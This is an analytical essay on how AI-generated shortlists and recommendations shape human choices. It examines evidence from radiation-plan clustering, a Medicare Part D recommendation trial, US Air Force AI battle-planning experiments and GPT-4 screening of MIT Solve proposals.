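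An unusual plan that has been absorbed into a cluster is unlikely to represent it. Suppose five plans in a cluster differ mainly in how well they spare the critical organs, with scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.78. The average is 0.58, so the method shows the doctor the closest plan, at 0.56, and never the one at 0.78. That plan must be worse on something else, or it would have dominated the others before the clustering. Cassimiro and colleagues regard avoiding outliers as an advantage, because a plan that excels on one measure may be fragile. This is a fair policy for a typical patient but the wrong one for an unusual patient, such as someone with a damaged organ, for whom the 0.78 plan could be right.

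Clustering by scores can also lose plans that send the radiation to different places, because it can't distinguish them. It can also waste places on the shortlist. P01's four representative plans were named "aggressive", "balanced", "robust" and "conservative". On all seven reported dose measures, the aggressive plan matched the robust one and the balanced plan matched the conservative one. A doctor would have seen four names for what looked like two dose profiles. The plans within each pair differed in how stable they were when the planners' weights changed.

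The names also make the remaining differences sound large, so a doctor needs the original figures more than the names. The researchers rescaled each measure so that the best of the four plans scored 1 and the worst scored 0. On that scale, the aggressive plan scored 1 for the lowest doses in the tumour and the conservative plan scored 0. In the original figures, the aggressive plan improved on a conventional plan by 0.92% and the conservative plan by 0.74%. The gap was wider for the brainstem, where the conservative plan improved on the conventional plan by 21% and the aggressive plan by 16%.

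Cassimiro and colleagues conclude that the method eliminates choice overload, but the study could not measure this because no clinicians took part. The method is also slow, because varying the weights took an average of 46 hours of computing per patient. The filtering and clustering took less than four seconds, and could in principle be applied to BRIGHT's plans, which take minutes to produce. Grouping the plans by where the radiation goes as well as by their scores, and letting doctors open each cluster to see the plans inside, would lose less information. Clustering might also have helped in case 5, where a representative plan from the high-coverage end would have shown the planners a part of the graph they never visited.

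## Recommending three drug insurance plans to older Americans

Older Americans often choose drug insurance alone, without the years of training and the colleagues that doctors can draw on when choosing a radiation plan. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people over 65, covers prescription drugs through Part D, in which private insurers sell subsidised plans. For 2017, Californians could choose among 22 stand-alone drug plans from 10 insurers. Researchers there tested a website that showed every plan and highlighted the three that an algorithm scored highest.

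### Why the cheapest plan is hard to find

Each plan charges a monthly premium, and members also pay part of the price of their drugs. Plans cover different drugs and set different prices, so the cheapest plan depends on what a person takes. Here are two invented plans, with costs per year:

| | Basic | Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $240 | $840 |
| Member's share of drug 1 | $120 | $120 |
| Member's share of drug 2 | $1,080 | $180 |
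| Total for someone who takes both drugs | $1,440 | $1,140 |
| Total for someone who takes only drug 1 | $360 | $960 |

Anyone who shops by premium will pick Basic, and a person who takes both drugs will overpay by $300. A computer can do this sum for all 22 plans, because insurers report their prices and coverage rules to Medicare every year. But the total doesn't account for future changes in prescriptions or for quality of service, which Medicare rates with up to five stars based on consumers' assessments. It also leaves out the insurer's reputation. Some participants interviewed for *Patient Experiences in Selecting a Medicare Part D Prescription Drug Plan* (Stults, Baskin and colleagues, 2016) said they would pay more for a company with a good one.

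In *Understanding the Complexity and Use Challenges of Medicare Plan Finder*, Lee, Harris and Rogers (2023) worked through Medicare's website for comparing plans and counted 10 steps for an experienced user and 32 for a novice to reach the same plan. *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?* (Hodson and Bruine de Bruin, 2025) reports that only about 10% switch each year. In 2009, only 5.2% had the cheapest plan for their needs, and people overspent by an average of $368 a year.

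### The trial

Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, describe the experiment, which ran during the enrolment period in late 2016. The researchers wrote to 29,451 patients of a large Californian medical group, all aged 66 to 85, and offered a $50 gift certificate for taking part. Only 1,185 people, or 4%, enrolled. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

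- **General information (384 people):** a reminder about the enrolment period and links to public resources, including Medicare's website.
- **Personalised information (391 people):** a new website called CHOICE, which showed what each plan would cost them.
- **Recommendations (410 people):** the same website, with a score for each plan and the top three highlighted as "recommended for you".

CHOICE imported each person's prescriptions from their medical records and let them correct the list. It then estimated their total cost under every plan, including the premium, and showed it beside the plan's star rating. Users could compare up to three plans in more detail. The site also marked their current plan so they could see what staying would cost.

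The score ran up to 100 and combined only the person's estimated cost and the plan's star rating, using an outside company's proprietary formula. Both versions of the site already showed the cost and the star rating, so the score added only that company's weighting of the two.

Both versions also listed the plans from the highest score to the lowest. People tend to favour whatever comes first, so if only one group had seen the best plans at the top, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the advice from the effect of the order. But because both versions used the same order, the trial can't show how much the order affected people's choices. It also can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the highlighting, or show whether highlighting three plans works better than highlighting one or five.

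### What changed

At the end, 928 people answered a survey. In the table, the figure for each version of CHOICE is the general-information group's result plus the estimated effect of that version.

| Outcome | General information | Personalised information | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plans | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Very satisfied with the process | 39% | 45% | 47% |
| Spent over an hour choosing | 75% | 81% | 83% |
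| Chose one of their three top-scoring plans | 39% | 44% | 45% |
| Change in expected cost | −$112 | −$170 | −$206 |

The early abstract, *Delegating Decision-Making to the Machine* (2018), gave the same rise in switching, 8 percentage points from a base of 28%. The abstract of the published version, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024), reports that the tool changed people's choices but gives no switching rate. Some accounts put the rise at 10 points, which is the estimate for people who used the site. About 81% of the survey respondents in the recommendations group had logged in, and 8 divided by 0.81 is about 10.

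*Evaluating a Patient-Centered Tool to Help Medicare Beneficiaries Choose Prescription Drug Plans* (AEA RCT Registry, 2019) used switching plans as one of four primary outcomes. Switching is an odd measure of a good decision, since a person who already has the best plan should keep it. Expected cost is a better measure, and the recommendations group had larger expected savings than the general-information group. These savings were forecast from people's existing prescriptions, and the study did not track what anyone later spent.

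The working paper describes the cost figures as monthly, which is almost certainly wrong; they make sense as dollars per year. People in the recommendations group who switched plans cut their expected cost by $595 on average. If that were a monthly figure, they would have saved over $7,000 a year, yet the average person would have spent only $843 a year in the top-scoring plan.

The distinction matters for *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*, a SIEPR policy brief by two of the researchers, which reports a saving of $71 a month and projects savings of $680 million a year nationwide. In the trial, 928 of the 29,451 people invited (3.15%) completed the study. If the same share of 25 million people took part and each saved $71 a month, they would save about $670 million a year. If each saved $71 a year, the total would be about $56 million, which would still be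 a good return on a tool that cost less than $1.8 million to develop.

The evidence that recommendations work better than information alone is weaker than the brief suggests. Switching rates for the two versions of CHOICE differed by 7 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.10). Chance could easily explain the differences between the two versions on every other outcome in the table.

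The most surprising result, in the fourth row, is that highlighting three plans raised the share of people who ended up in one of them by only about one percentage point, compared with showing the same list without highlights. The estimate is imprecise, and many people already had a top-scoring plan before the trial. Still, more than half of the people offered recommendations ended up in a plan the site had not recommended to them. This was possible because the site still listed the other 19 plans, whereas the wildfire system blocked every move outside its set.

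### Why advice took more time

In an interview for Stanford Health Policy's *Machine-learning expert recommendations can influence Medicare Part D choice*, Bundorf said it was a surprise that people took longer to choose when they had a recommendation, and suggested that a tool designed around patients makes them more engaged in the decision. The working paper adds that people may be willing to spend time if they can spend it productively.

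The records from the website support this. People who used the version with recommendations scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a combined index of clicks and time spent on the site than people who used the version without them. A highlighted plan may give people something specific to investigate. Someone who finds that their own plan ranks fourteenth will want to know why, how the top three differ and whether their pharmacy accepts them. Switching plans also takes extra effort. By contrast, bookmarks made people choose faster in the poster experiment, where nobody stood to lose hundreds of dollars.

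People had spent longer on the choice and were happier with the process, but Primary Care Collaborative's *Using an Online Decision Aid to Help Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that the three groups did not differ in how conflicted they felt about the decision or in how much they knew about Part D.

### Changing beliefs or changing priorities

Bundorf and colleagues argue that advice can change a choice in two ways. It can correct what people believe about a plan's features, which they call learning. It can also change how much weight people give to each feature, which they call interpretation. In their model, the value of a plan to a person is roughly

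value = (weight on cost × cost) + (weight on stars × stars) + (weight on brand × brand) + everything else.

The weight on cost is negative, and people choose the plan that seems to have the highest value. They can choose the wrong plan because they misjudge cost or are unsure how much a star should matter to them.

Comparing the three groups can test for both. Personalised information should change only beliefs about the plans, so a difference between the first two groups points to learning. The recommendations group had the same facts as the personalised-information group, so a difference between those two points to interpretation. Based on the plans people held before the trial, the researchers found no difference in priorities between the groups.

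They found evidence of both. People with personalised information chose as if an extra star was worth $740, while people with recommendations chose as if it was worth $483. In the version published in 2024, the recommendations reduced the value of an extra star by 37% and the value of the most popular brand by 14%.

Comparing Basic and Plus shows why the second channel is more troubling. Suppose Basic has three stars and Plus has four, and two people, Ann and Bea, each take only drug 1. Plus would cost each of them $600 more a year for one extra star.

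| | Extra cost of Plus, as she believes | Value she puts on a star | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, before using the site | $100 | $500 | Plus |
| Ann, after seeing the costs | $600 | $500 | Basic |
| Bea, before seeing the scores | $600 | $740 | Plus |
| Bea, after seeing the scores | $600 | $483 | Basic |

The website corrected a fact that Ann had wrong, and she would probably be grateful. Bea had her facts right and was willing to pay $600 for better service, until she saw a score that rated Basic as the better plan. If she only vaguely understood what the stars measure, the score may have helped her. But if she had once spent a month fighting an insurer over a bill, her $740 was a considered judgement that the company that wrote the formula knew nothing about.

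The estimates do not prove that anyone's priorities changed, because the model infers the weights from what people chose. Someone who trusts the website and picks a highlighted plan without further thought looks the same in the data as someone who has decided that star ratings matter less. The first person might go back to choosing as before if the label were removed. The dollar values are also imprecise, with standard errors of about $100 each.

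The model's estimates imply that people in the general-information group valued a star at about $500, close to the figure for people with recommendations. So personalised information seems to have raised the value people placed on a star, and the score seems to have brought it back down. The effect of the information is harder to interpret than that of the score, because CHOICE showed people all 22 plans, while people in the general-information group may have considered only a few.

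The researchers also used the model to simulate choices for everyone they had invited. These choices cost an average of $239 a year more than the plan with the top score when the model used the priorities of the general-information group, and $129 more when it used those of the recommendations group. Bundorf and colleagues point out that some people may be paying for things the score doesn't include, such as a familiar insurer or protection against a future illness, so the extra spending isn't necessarily waste.

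Giving everyone the same weights pushes people with different needs towards the same plans. An algorithm could instead learn the weights from the choices of similar people, but if many of them overpay out of habit, it will learn to recommend overpaying. Another option is to ask each user how much a better-rated plan is worth to them and let them watch the ranking change as they adjust their answer. The trial did not test this, but it would at least let Bea see that she disagreed with the score about the value of a star, not about the facts. SIEPR's brief says people need to be able to evaluate the criteria behind a recommendation to protect themselves from fraud and manipulation.

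### Who used the tool

The people who enrolled were not typical. They were younger, richer, more often white and more active online than those who did not enroll, and they lived in one of the wealthiest parts of the country. Even in the general-information group, 28% switched plans, nearly three times the national rate.

Of the people with access to CHOICE, 30% never logged in. Among survey respondents with access to the recommendations, those who logged in were 27 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who did not. Only about 10 of those points were due to the site. The other 17 arose because people who logged in were already more likely to shop around. A company that judged its tool by comparing users with non-users would overstate the effect almost threefold.

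Bundorf and colleagues then estimated who would have benefited most. To find groups that responded differently to the tool, they used an algorithm that repeatedly splits participants by characteristics such as age, income and use of online medical records. They used these patterns to predict the response of all 29,451 people they had invited. They predicted that the recommendations would have raised switching by about 11 percentage points among those who did not take part, compared with 8 points among those who did. Of the fifth of people with the smallest predicted response, 99% had used their online medical records, compared with 39% of the fifth with the largest.

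This prediction is less certain than the trial's main results. The researchers could not rule out that the tool affects everyone equally, and they had to extrapolate from a few hundred keen internet users to people who rarely go online. Someone who has never opened an online medical record might respond strongly to good advice but still give up at the login page. The low enrolment, however, was observed directly, and CHOICE did not help the 96% who did not enrol.

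### Reaching people who don't ask

Simpler help can work if it reaches people. Hodson and Bruine de Bruin describe an experiment in which a letter showing personalised savings raised switching by 11 points, from 17% to 28%. In CHOICE, recommendations raised switching by less, and personalised information alone raised it by only one point. The letter needed no login, and its readers had not volunteered for help with shopping, so more of them may have been unaware that they were overpaying.

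Even personal advice often fails to persuade people. In another study in the same review, student pharmacists advised 123 people with Part D plans. Nine in ten stood to save money, with a median saving of $98, but only 45% accepted the offer to switch. Some may have thought $98 too little to bother switching, and others may have doubted the advice. *An evaluation of strategies commonly used by health advocate programs*, a 2026 experiment on choosing a care provider, found that recommendations moved people towards cheaper providers more than testimonials or waived fees did, but that mistrust weakened the effect.

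An adviser can also use the software on a customer's behalf. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020) studied the large-scale introduction of an AI tool for experts who help people choose health insurance. With an adviser, the customer doesn't have to use the website, and a good adviser can ask about the bill that Bea spent a month disputing. But if the adviser simply reads out the top score, the customer still gets a recommendation based on the formula's priorities.

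A trial at 255 clinics in New York put recommendations about drug costs into the clinics' systems, so patients did not have to seek them out. Desai reports that patients' costs fell by 11%. For the most expensive types of drug, the share of prescriptions that patients collected rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the gains were largest among patients from the poorest communities. CHOICE had attracted better-off people. The clinics were helping people pay for a prescription rather than choose a year of insurance, but the result suggests that the way advice reaches people can matter as much as its content.

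Hodson and Bruine de Bruin also mention default plans as a possible policy. For example, Medicare could move people into their top-scoring plan unless they objected. That would reach nearly everyone who never logs in, and many of them would save money. But it would also put Bea in Basic without her seeing that Plus had an extra star.

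## AI-generated battle plans in US Air Force experiments

An officer directing a battle may have minutes to choose a plan, while Medicare shoppers have weeks to choose theirs. In military planning, a "course of action" is one possible way of carrying out a mission. To strike an airfield, for example, bombers could come in from the sea behind jamming aircraft, or take a longer route overland that needs more refuelling. Traditionally, a commander's staff spends days or weeks preparing a few courses of action. For each one, they estimate what resources it would use, how the enemy might respond and how it would probably turn out. The commander then picks one. Because the staff choose which courses of action to prepare, the commander never sees most of the possible plans.

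Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The tests are two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams write the tools during each experiment, and battle managers try them in simulated battles.

### DASH-2: 300 answers to each problem

The second sprint, in July 2025, was about finding the best available weapon for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes tools that took in each order, listed the suitable weapons from best to worst and often explained the ranking. An answer could, for example, combine two aircraft carrying different weapons with a supporting surveillance plane and a data link.

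*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports a comparison from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the sprints. Staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The tools therefore took about 1/120 of the time and produced plans at about 400 times the rate. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. The two officers were probably counting different things, so relying on any one of these ratios would be unwise.

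Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to read one tool's solutions to a single problem and 100 hours to read all of that tool's solutions. With only an hour for all 20 problems, that person could read three of the 300 solutions to each, so the ranking determines which 1% they consider.

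There may have been fewer than 300 distinct options. The tools updated their rankings as the battle changed, so some of the solutions may have been new versions of earlier ones.

### The same error rate on a longer list

The official release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Claude was more cautious and said that not all of the AI's plans would work. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that relies on an infrared-guided weapon when the sky is cloudy.

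Both statements can be true, because a tool with the same error rate as a person makes more errors if it writes more plans. The table shows the average number of unusable plans at three validity rates. The first two rates come from one company's tool in DASH-2, before and after a possible correction, and the third is the best result from DASH-3.

| Share of plans that are valid | Unusable out of 3 | Out of 10 | Out of 300 |
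|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.9 | 3 | 90 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1 | 30 |
| 97% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9 |

Claude described the errors as subtle, which would make ninety bad plans harder to spot and so a bigger problem. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors also take more expertise to correct.

The errors also tend to come in groups. According to Ohlund, a single change to the algorithm would have made more than 90% of that company's recommendations valid, up from about 70%. If so, one fault caused over two-thirds of the tool's bad recommendations. Programmers can fix such a fault with one change, but until they do, it is dangerous for a battle manager who reads only the top of the list. A tool that ignores cloud, for example, could fill the first ten places with infrared weapons.

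### Checking plans before anyone sees them

Software can test plans for validity before it presents them. For example, it could flag any plan that uses an infrared weapon in heavy cloud, sends an aircraft further than its fuel allows or fires a missile from out of range. These checks take little computing time and spare the battle manager from reading plans that cannot work.

The software should check the plans before it cuts the list. Suppose it keeps the top ten of 300 plans and then finds that six of them fail because they depend on infrared weapons on a cloudy day. The battle manager gets only four plans, although the software could have offered ten that pass if it had checked all 300 first.

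Deleting every plan that fails would discard some that, according to Claude, needed only a small change to become viable. A plan with the wrong missile, for example, may have the best route. The software could try another missile and check the plan again, or show the plan with the fault marked.

A check can catch only the problems that somebody wrote a rule for. Programmers who forgot about cloud cover when they built the planner may well forget it again in the checker, so a separate team should write the rules. Claude said that two weeks was too short to build in all the checks and balances, and expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to confirm that plans were viable. A person can check three plans properly but would struggle to do the same for 300.

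Plans also differ in how badly they fail. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan military operations, gives more weight to severe faults and includes vetoes in its scoring. Without a veto, a plan that scores 1 on route, timing and fuel but 0 on whether its weapon can see the target would average 0.75. The test sensibly gives no credit for fluent writing, since an LLM can write fluently about a plan that won't work.

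### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In the third sprint, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to develop fuller courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

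This compares the best tool with human performance in general. Seven teams built tools, and the public reports give a validity rate for only one of them. Comparing the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, would be fairer. The reports also don't give the number of plans behind each percentage or state whether the graders knew which plans came from a machine.

Ohlund offered other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and people often forgot or misremembered it.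 The company with the 97% score had reorganised all this material beforehand so its software could read it.

Planners in a real war would face some of these handicaps, along with stress and unfamiliar problems, so a tool that stores every missile's range would help them. But they probably wouldn't have time to clean up the spreadsheets first, and the result is little evidence of how the tool would perform with messy data.

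The 97% is also a poor measure of how well the tools handled cloud, because the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as closed airfields by hand. It is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the fault that Claude described after DASH-2.

The low human score is still a reason to want more plans. If each plan has a 48% chance of being viable and the chances are independent, a staff that writes three plans has about a one in seven chance of producing no viable plan. A crew could also use the AI's plans as drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of them "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

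### Experiments in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools together in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes three steps:

1. One tool recommends what actions to take against a target.
2. A second tool ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action.
3. A third tool adds the support that each ranked match needs, which turns it into a course of action.

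A chain like this can pass errors along. If each tool is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Omissions also carry through. If the first tool never suggests jamming a radar, the other two will only produce plans for other actions, such as bombing it.

Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and with the tool they could finish five or six. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way but early trends resembled those of previous experiments (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). The published accounts give no validity rate.

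Another DASH followed in July. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that the researchers concluded a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Such problems would test a shortlist better than matching weapons to targets does, but Henley gives no figures on the quality of the plans or the decisions either.

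The tools are spreading to wargames, in which staff play out a conflict to test their ideas. On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, the department's director of studies and analysis, said that the department was using AI tools to explore courses of action for its own side and planned to use them for the enemy's side too (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). This could help staff work out how the enemy might respond to each plan, which is the part of traditional planning that a long list makes hardest.

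The public reports on all these experiments omit most of what a curator would want to know. DASH-2's tools ranked solutions by the commander's intent, a statement of what the commander wants to achieve, but the reports do not explain how the software turned that statement into a ranking or how far down the list people read. Ohlund had hoped DASH-3 would help show each plan's risks and what it might gain or lose. Its tools did account for risk, but the reports do not describe what risks crews saw on screen.

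There is also no public evidence that AI-generated plans helped commanders choose better. Ohlund compared a battle manager to a staff officer who packages options for a general. The published results measure how quickly and accurately people and machines prepared the options, not how well commanders chose among them. To measure those choices, the Air Force could give groups of commanders the same problem with 3, 10 or 300 plans, include some faulty ones, and count how often each group picked a plan that worked.

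### More plans or fewer?

Two years before DASH-2, the psychologist Paul Ward argued against judging such tools by how many plans they produce. In *Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority*, Ward (2023) reviewed research on giving decision-makers more or less choice, and criticized some practitioners for confusing what AI does well, processing information, with what a commander needs. These practitioners try to provide more, better, or more novel courses of action whatever the situation. Ward thinks an intelligent system should instead protect people from information overload.

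According to the review, more information and choice make people more confident in their decisions but can also cause choice overload, so a commander may feel surer of a worse plan. Unfamiliar options and difficult decisions raise the risk of overload. The crews in DASH-3 had unfamiliar options, a complex problem and very little time, so Ward would expect a long list to hurt them.

However, the experiments on set size show no harm on average, so Ward's argument is stronger for these conditions than as a general rule. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) even lists a lighter mental burden on commanders as a benefit of AI planning. The burden probably depends on whether the software also sorts and checks the plans it generates.

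There are also good arguments for speed and breadth. Even a good plan is useless if it arrives too late, and War on the Rocks (2026) accepts that machines may have to act faster than people can in missile defence. Breadth helps when a battle changes and the first plan stops working. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber with several possible approaches, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft. If the staff have already explored them all, the commander can switch approaches without starting again.

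A wide search can also find options that people would miss. In DefenseScoop's account of DASH-2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he automatically thought of an RC-135 surveillance aircraft when a target needed investigating. A satellite might do the job without putting an aircrew in danger.

This strongly supports generating many plans but gives little reason to show them all. Mucheberger only needed to see one plan with a satellite, rather than look for it among 300. The software could search widely, remove plans that fail its checks and show one from each distinct approach, much as clustering does for radiation plans. The other plans should remain available in case the situation changes. Such a system could satisfy both Ward and Ohlund if the few plans it shows really differ.

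Ranking the plans would also give a great deal of power to whoever designs the ranking. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* argues that when AI ranks, frames and narrows information, it constrains a commander's independent judgement, even though the commander still formally decides. When systems are more autonomous, human influence shifts to the people who design and authorise them.

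A capable enemy can also exploit the ranking by learning how the software prioritises and where its blind spots are. War on the Rocks describes exercises in which one side lost about half its forces because decoys drew its strikes while the real threats moved freely. Showing a commander more plans would not help if the software had made the same mistake in all of them. It would be more useful to include at least one plan that assumes the most attractive targets are decoys.

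## Screening a large pool of proposals with AI

Better evidence of how people act on an AI's advice comes from MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology organisation that funds ventures with a social purpose. More than 2,200 applicants entered its 2024 competitions. Staff normally reject about half of the entries before outside judges see any. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested how AI advice changes that first cut.

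The researchers drew 48 entries at random from the 531 in a health competition, and 228 people screened them. Of these, 72 worked for MIT Solve or had other ties to it, and counted as experts. Another 113 were business undergraduates, and 43 came from a leadership programme for low-income students and recent graduates. Together they made 3,002 decisions. Each person worked under two of three conditions:

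- **No advice:** the application alone.
- **Recommendation:** the application, plus a pass or fail from the LLM GPT-4 on each criterion.
- **Rationale:** the same recommendations, plus GPT-4's written reasons for them.

An entry had to meet five criteria: it had to (1) be complete, appropriate and intelligible, (2) have at least a prototype, (3) address the challenge, (4) depend on technology, and (5) be good enough to deserve a judge's time. MIT Solve's screeners regard the second, third and fourth as objective and the first and last as subjective. The first takes judgement because screeners have to decide whether an application is "appropriate".

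The researchers deliberately made the AI strict. Their prompt told GPT-4 to reject anything that did not clearly meet the criterion, and an entry failed if GPT-4 put its chance of meeting any one criterion below 75%. An entry with 95% on four criteria and 74% on the fifth would fail. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 entries, or 42%.

| | No advice | Recommendation | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that people passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
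| Agreement with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI passed an entry | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when it failed one on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreement when it failed one on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the rise in agreement came from the recommendation alone. The rationale added only 2 points overall, but 12 points when the AI rejected an entry on subjective grounds. The overall effect on pass rates was similar for experts and non-experts.

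Everyone, including the "no advice" group, could open an AI-written summary of each entry, and a summary can sway a reader too.

### Why the rationale mattered for judgement calls

If the AI reports that a venture has no prototype, a screener can check this against the applicant's answer about the venture's stage of development. The recommendation already shows which criterion to check, so a paragraph of reasons adds little. But screeners have no such answer to check when the AI recommends rejecting an entry because it doesn't deserve a judge's time. In interviews, screeners said that people often give an entry the benefit of the doubt when they have no clear reason to reject it. A fluent rationale gives them a reason to reject the entry, even when the rationale is poor.

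Agreement also had more room to rise on the subjective failures, because screeners who saw only the recommendation agreed with 44% of them, compared with 82% of the objective ones.

Time pressure may also have increased the rationale's influence. The screen showed a countdown of two and a half minutes for each entry. GPT-4 wrote around 200 words of reasons per criterion, so reading the reasons for all five criteria would take roughly four minutes. People took about as long to decide in all three conditions, which suggests that any time they spent on the AI's reasons reduced the time they spent on the application.

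Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks as a measure of engagement. They conclude that, among people shown a rationale, those who engaged more with an entry were more likely to override an objective failure. I don't think their estimates show this. In all three conditions, people who clicked more passed fewer entries with an objective failure, and the rationale only weakened that pattern. Rejecting an entry also meant selecting the criterion it had failed, which could have added clicks.

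### Does agreement mean a better decision?

Agreement with the AI shows how far people moved towards its answers, and those answers depended on a cutoff that the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. A screener who rejected every entry unread would have agreed with the AI 58% of the time, more often than the people who read the entries without advice. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the experiment, nevertheless describes the rationales as particularly effective, citing people's greater willingness to follow them.

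A better test is whether screeners passed better entries. MIT Solve judges separately rated all 48 entries, and the table shows how much higher the judges rated the entries that screeners passed than those that screeners failed.

| Judges' rating | No advice | Recommendation | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
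| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Recommendations with and without a rationale both helped people separate stronger entries from weaker ones, by the judges' standards. Those with a rationale did no better than those without, and did slightly worse on three of the four ratings. These small differences may well be noise, because the ratings cover only 48 entries, no matter how many people screened each one.

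A revised version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reaches much the same conclusion and adds that rationales may lead people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. An even newer version compares the decisions with those of an expert panel. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that, in this version, recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with rationales did not and "substantially" increased the number of good ideas that people rejected. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that people with rationales let fewer poor ideas through. If so, the rationales mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

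Explanations sometimes raise accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an explanation raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that chance could explain. If an AI is right 80% of the time, anything that makes people follow it more often will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its errors. However, in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), LLM-written explanations made people rely on the AI somewhat more without substantially changing how often they were right.

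*AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer difficult questions or decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident.

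MIT Solve's screeners could only pass or fail an entry. A third option, to ask for a second opinion, might get little use even from unsure screeners once they had seen the AI's answer. Several of the screeners suggested forming their own view before seeing the AI's. That would take longer, but it would also leave a record of how often the AI changed their minds.

### The good proposals that nobody sees again

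A screener can make two kinds of error. If it passes a poor proposal (a false positive), a judge wastes some time on it but then discovers the mistake. If it rejects a good proposal (a false negative), nobody reads that proposal again. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the failures of screening as "by construction, invisible".

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are excellent, and has time to read 100 properly. It could use either of two AI filters:

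| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent proposals passed | 15 | 8 |
| Other proposals passed | 85 | 92 |
| Excellent proposals rejected | 5 | 12 |
| Other proposals rejected | 895 | 888 |

Filter B rejects most of the excellent proposals, but the judges would probably be pleased with it, because 8% of the proposals they read were excellent, compared with 2% of the original pool. They don't know that the pool contained 20 excellent proposals, so they can't tell whether the filter rejected excellent proposals or few were submitted that year. After reading 92 ordinary proposals, they may even ask for a stricter filter, which would tend to reject more of the excellent ones.

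The only way to find the missing proposals is to read some of the rejects. A random sample of 100 of the 900 rejects has a 45% chance of including at least one excellent proposal under filter A, and a 76% chance under filter B. Finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because the rejects could still include as many as 25 excellent proposals (at the 95% confidence level).

Reading another 100 proposals doubles the judges' work. An organisation that runs a competition every year could read 20 rejects each year and combine the results. It could also read more of the proposals just below the cutoff, where mistakes are probably most common. But some of the sample should be random, since the AI may give an unfamiliar idea a very low score. Judges should receive the rejects mixed in with the passes, without the AI's verdicts or reasons, since they may otherwise just agree with the AI.

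People reject unusual ideas too. *Innovating with Generative AI* cites research in which people who said they valued creativity still associated novelty with impracticality. Having people read a sample of the proposals an AI filter rejected can show how the filter performs, but those readers may miss some of the same good ideas it missed.

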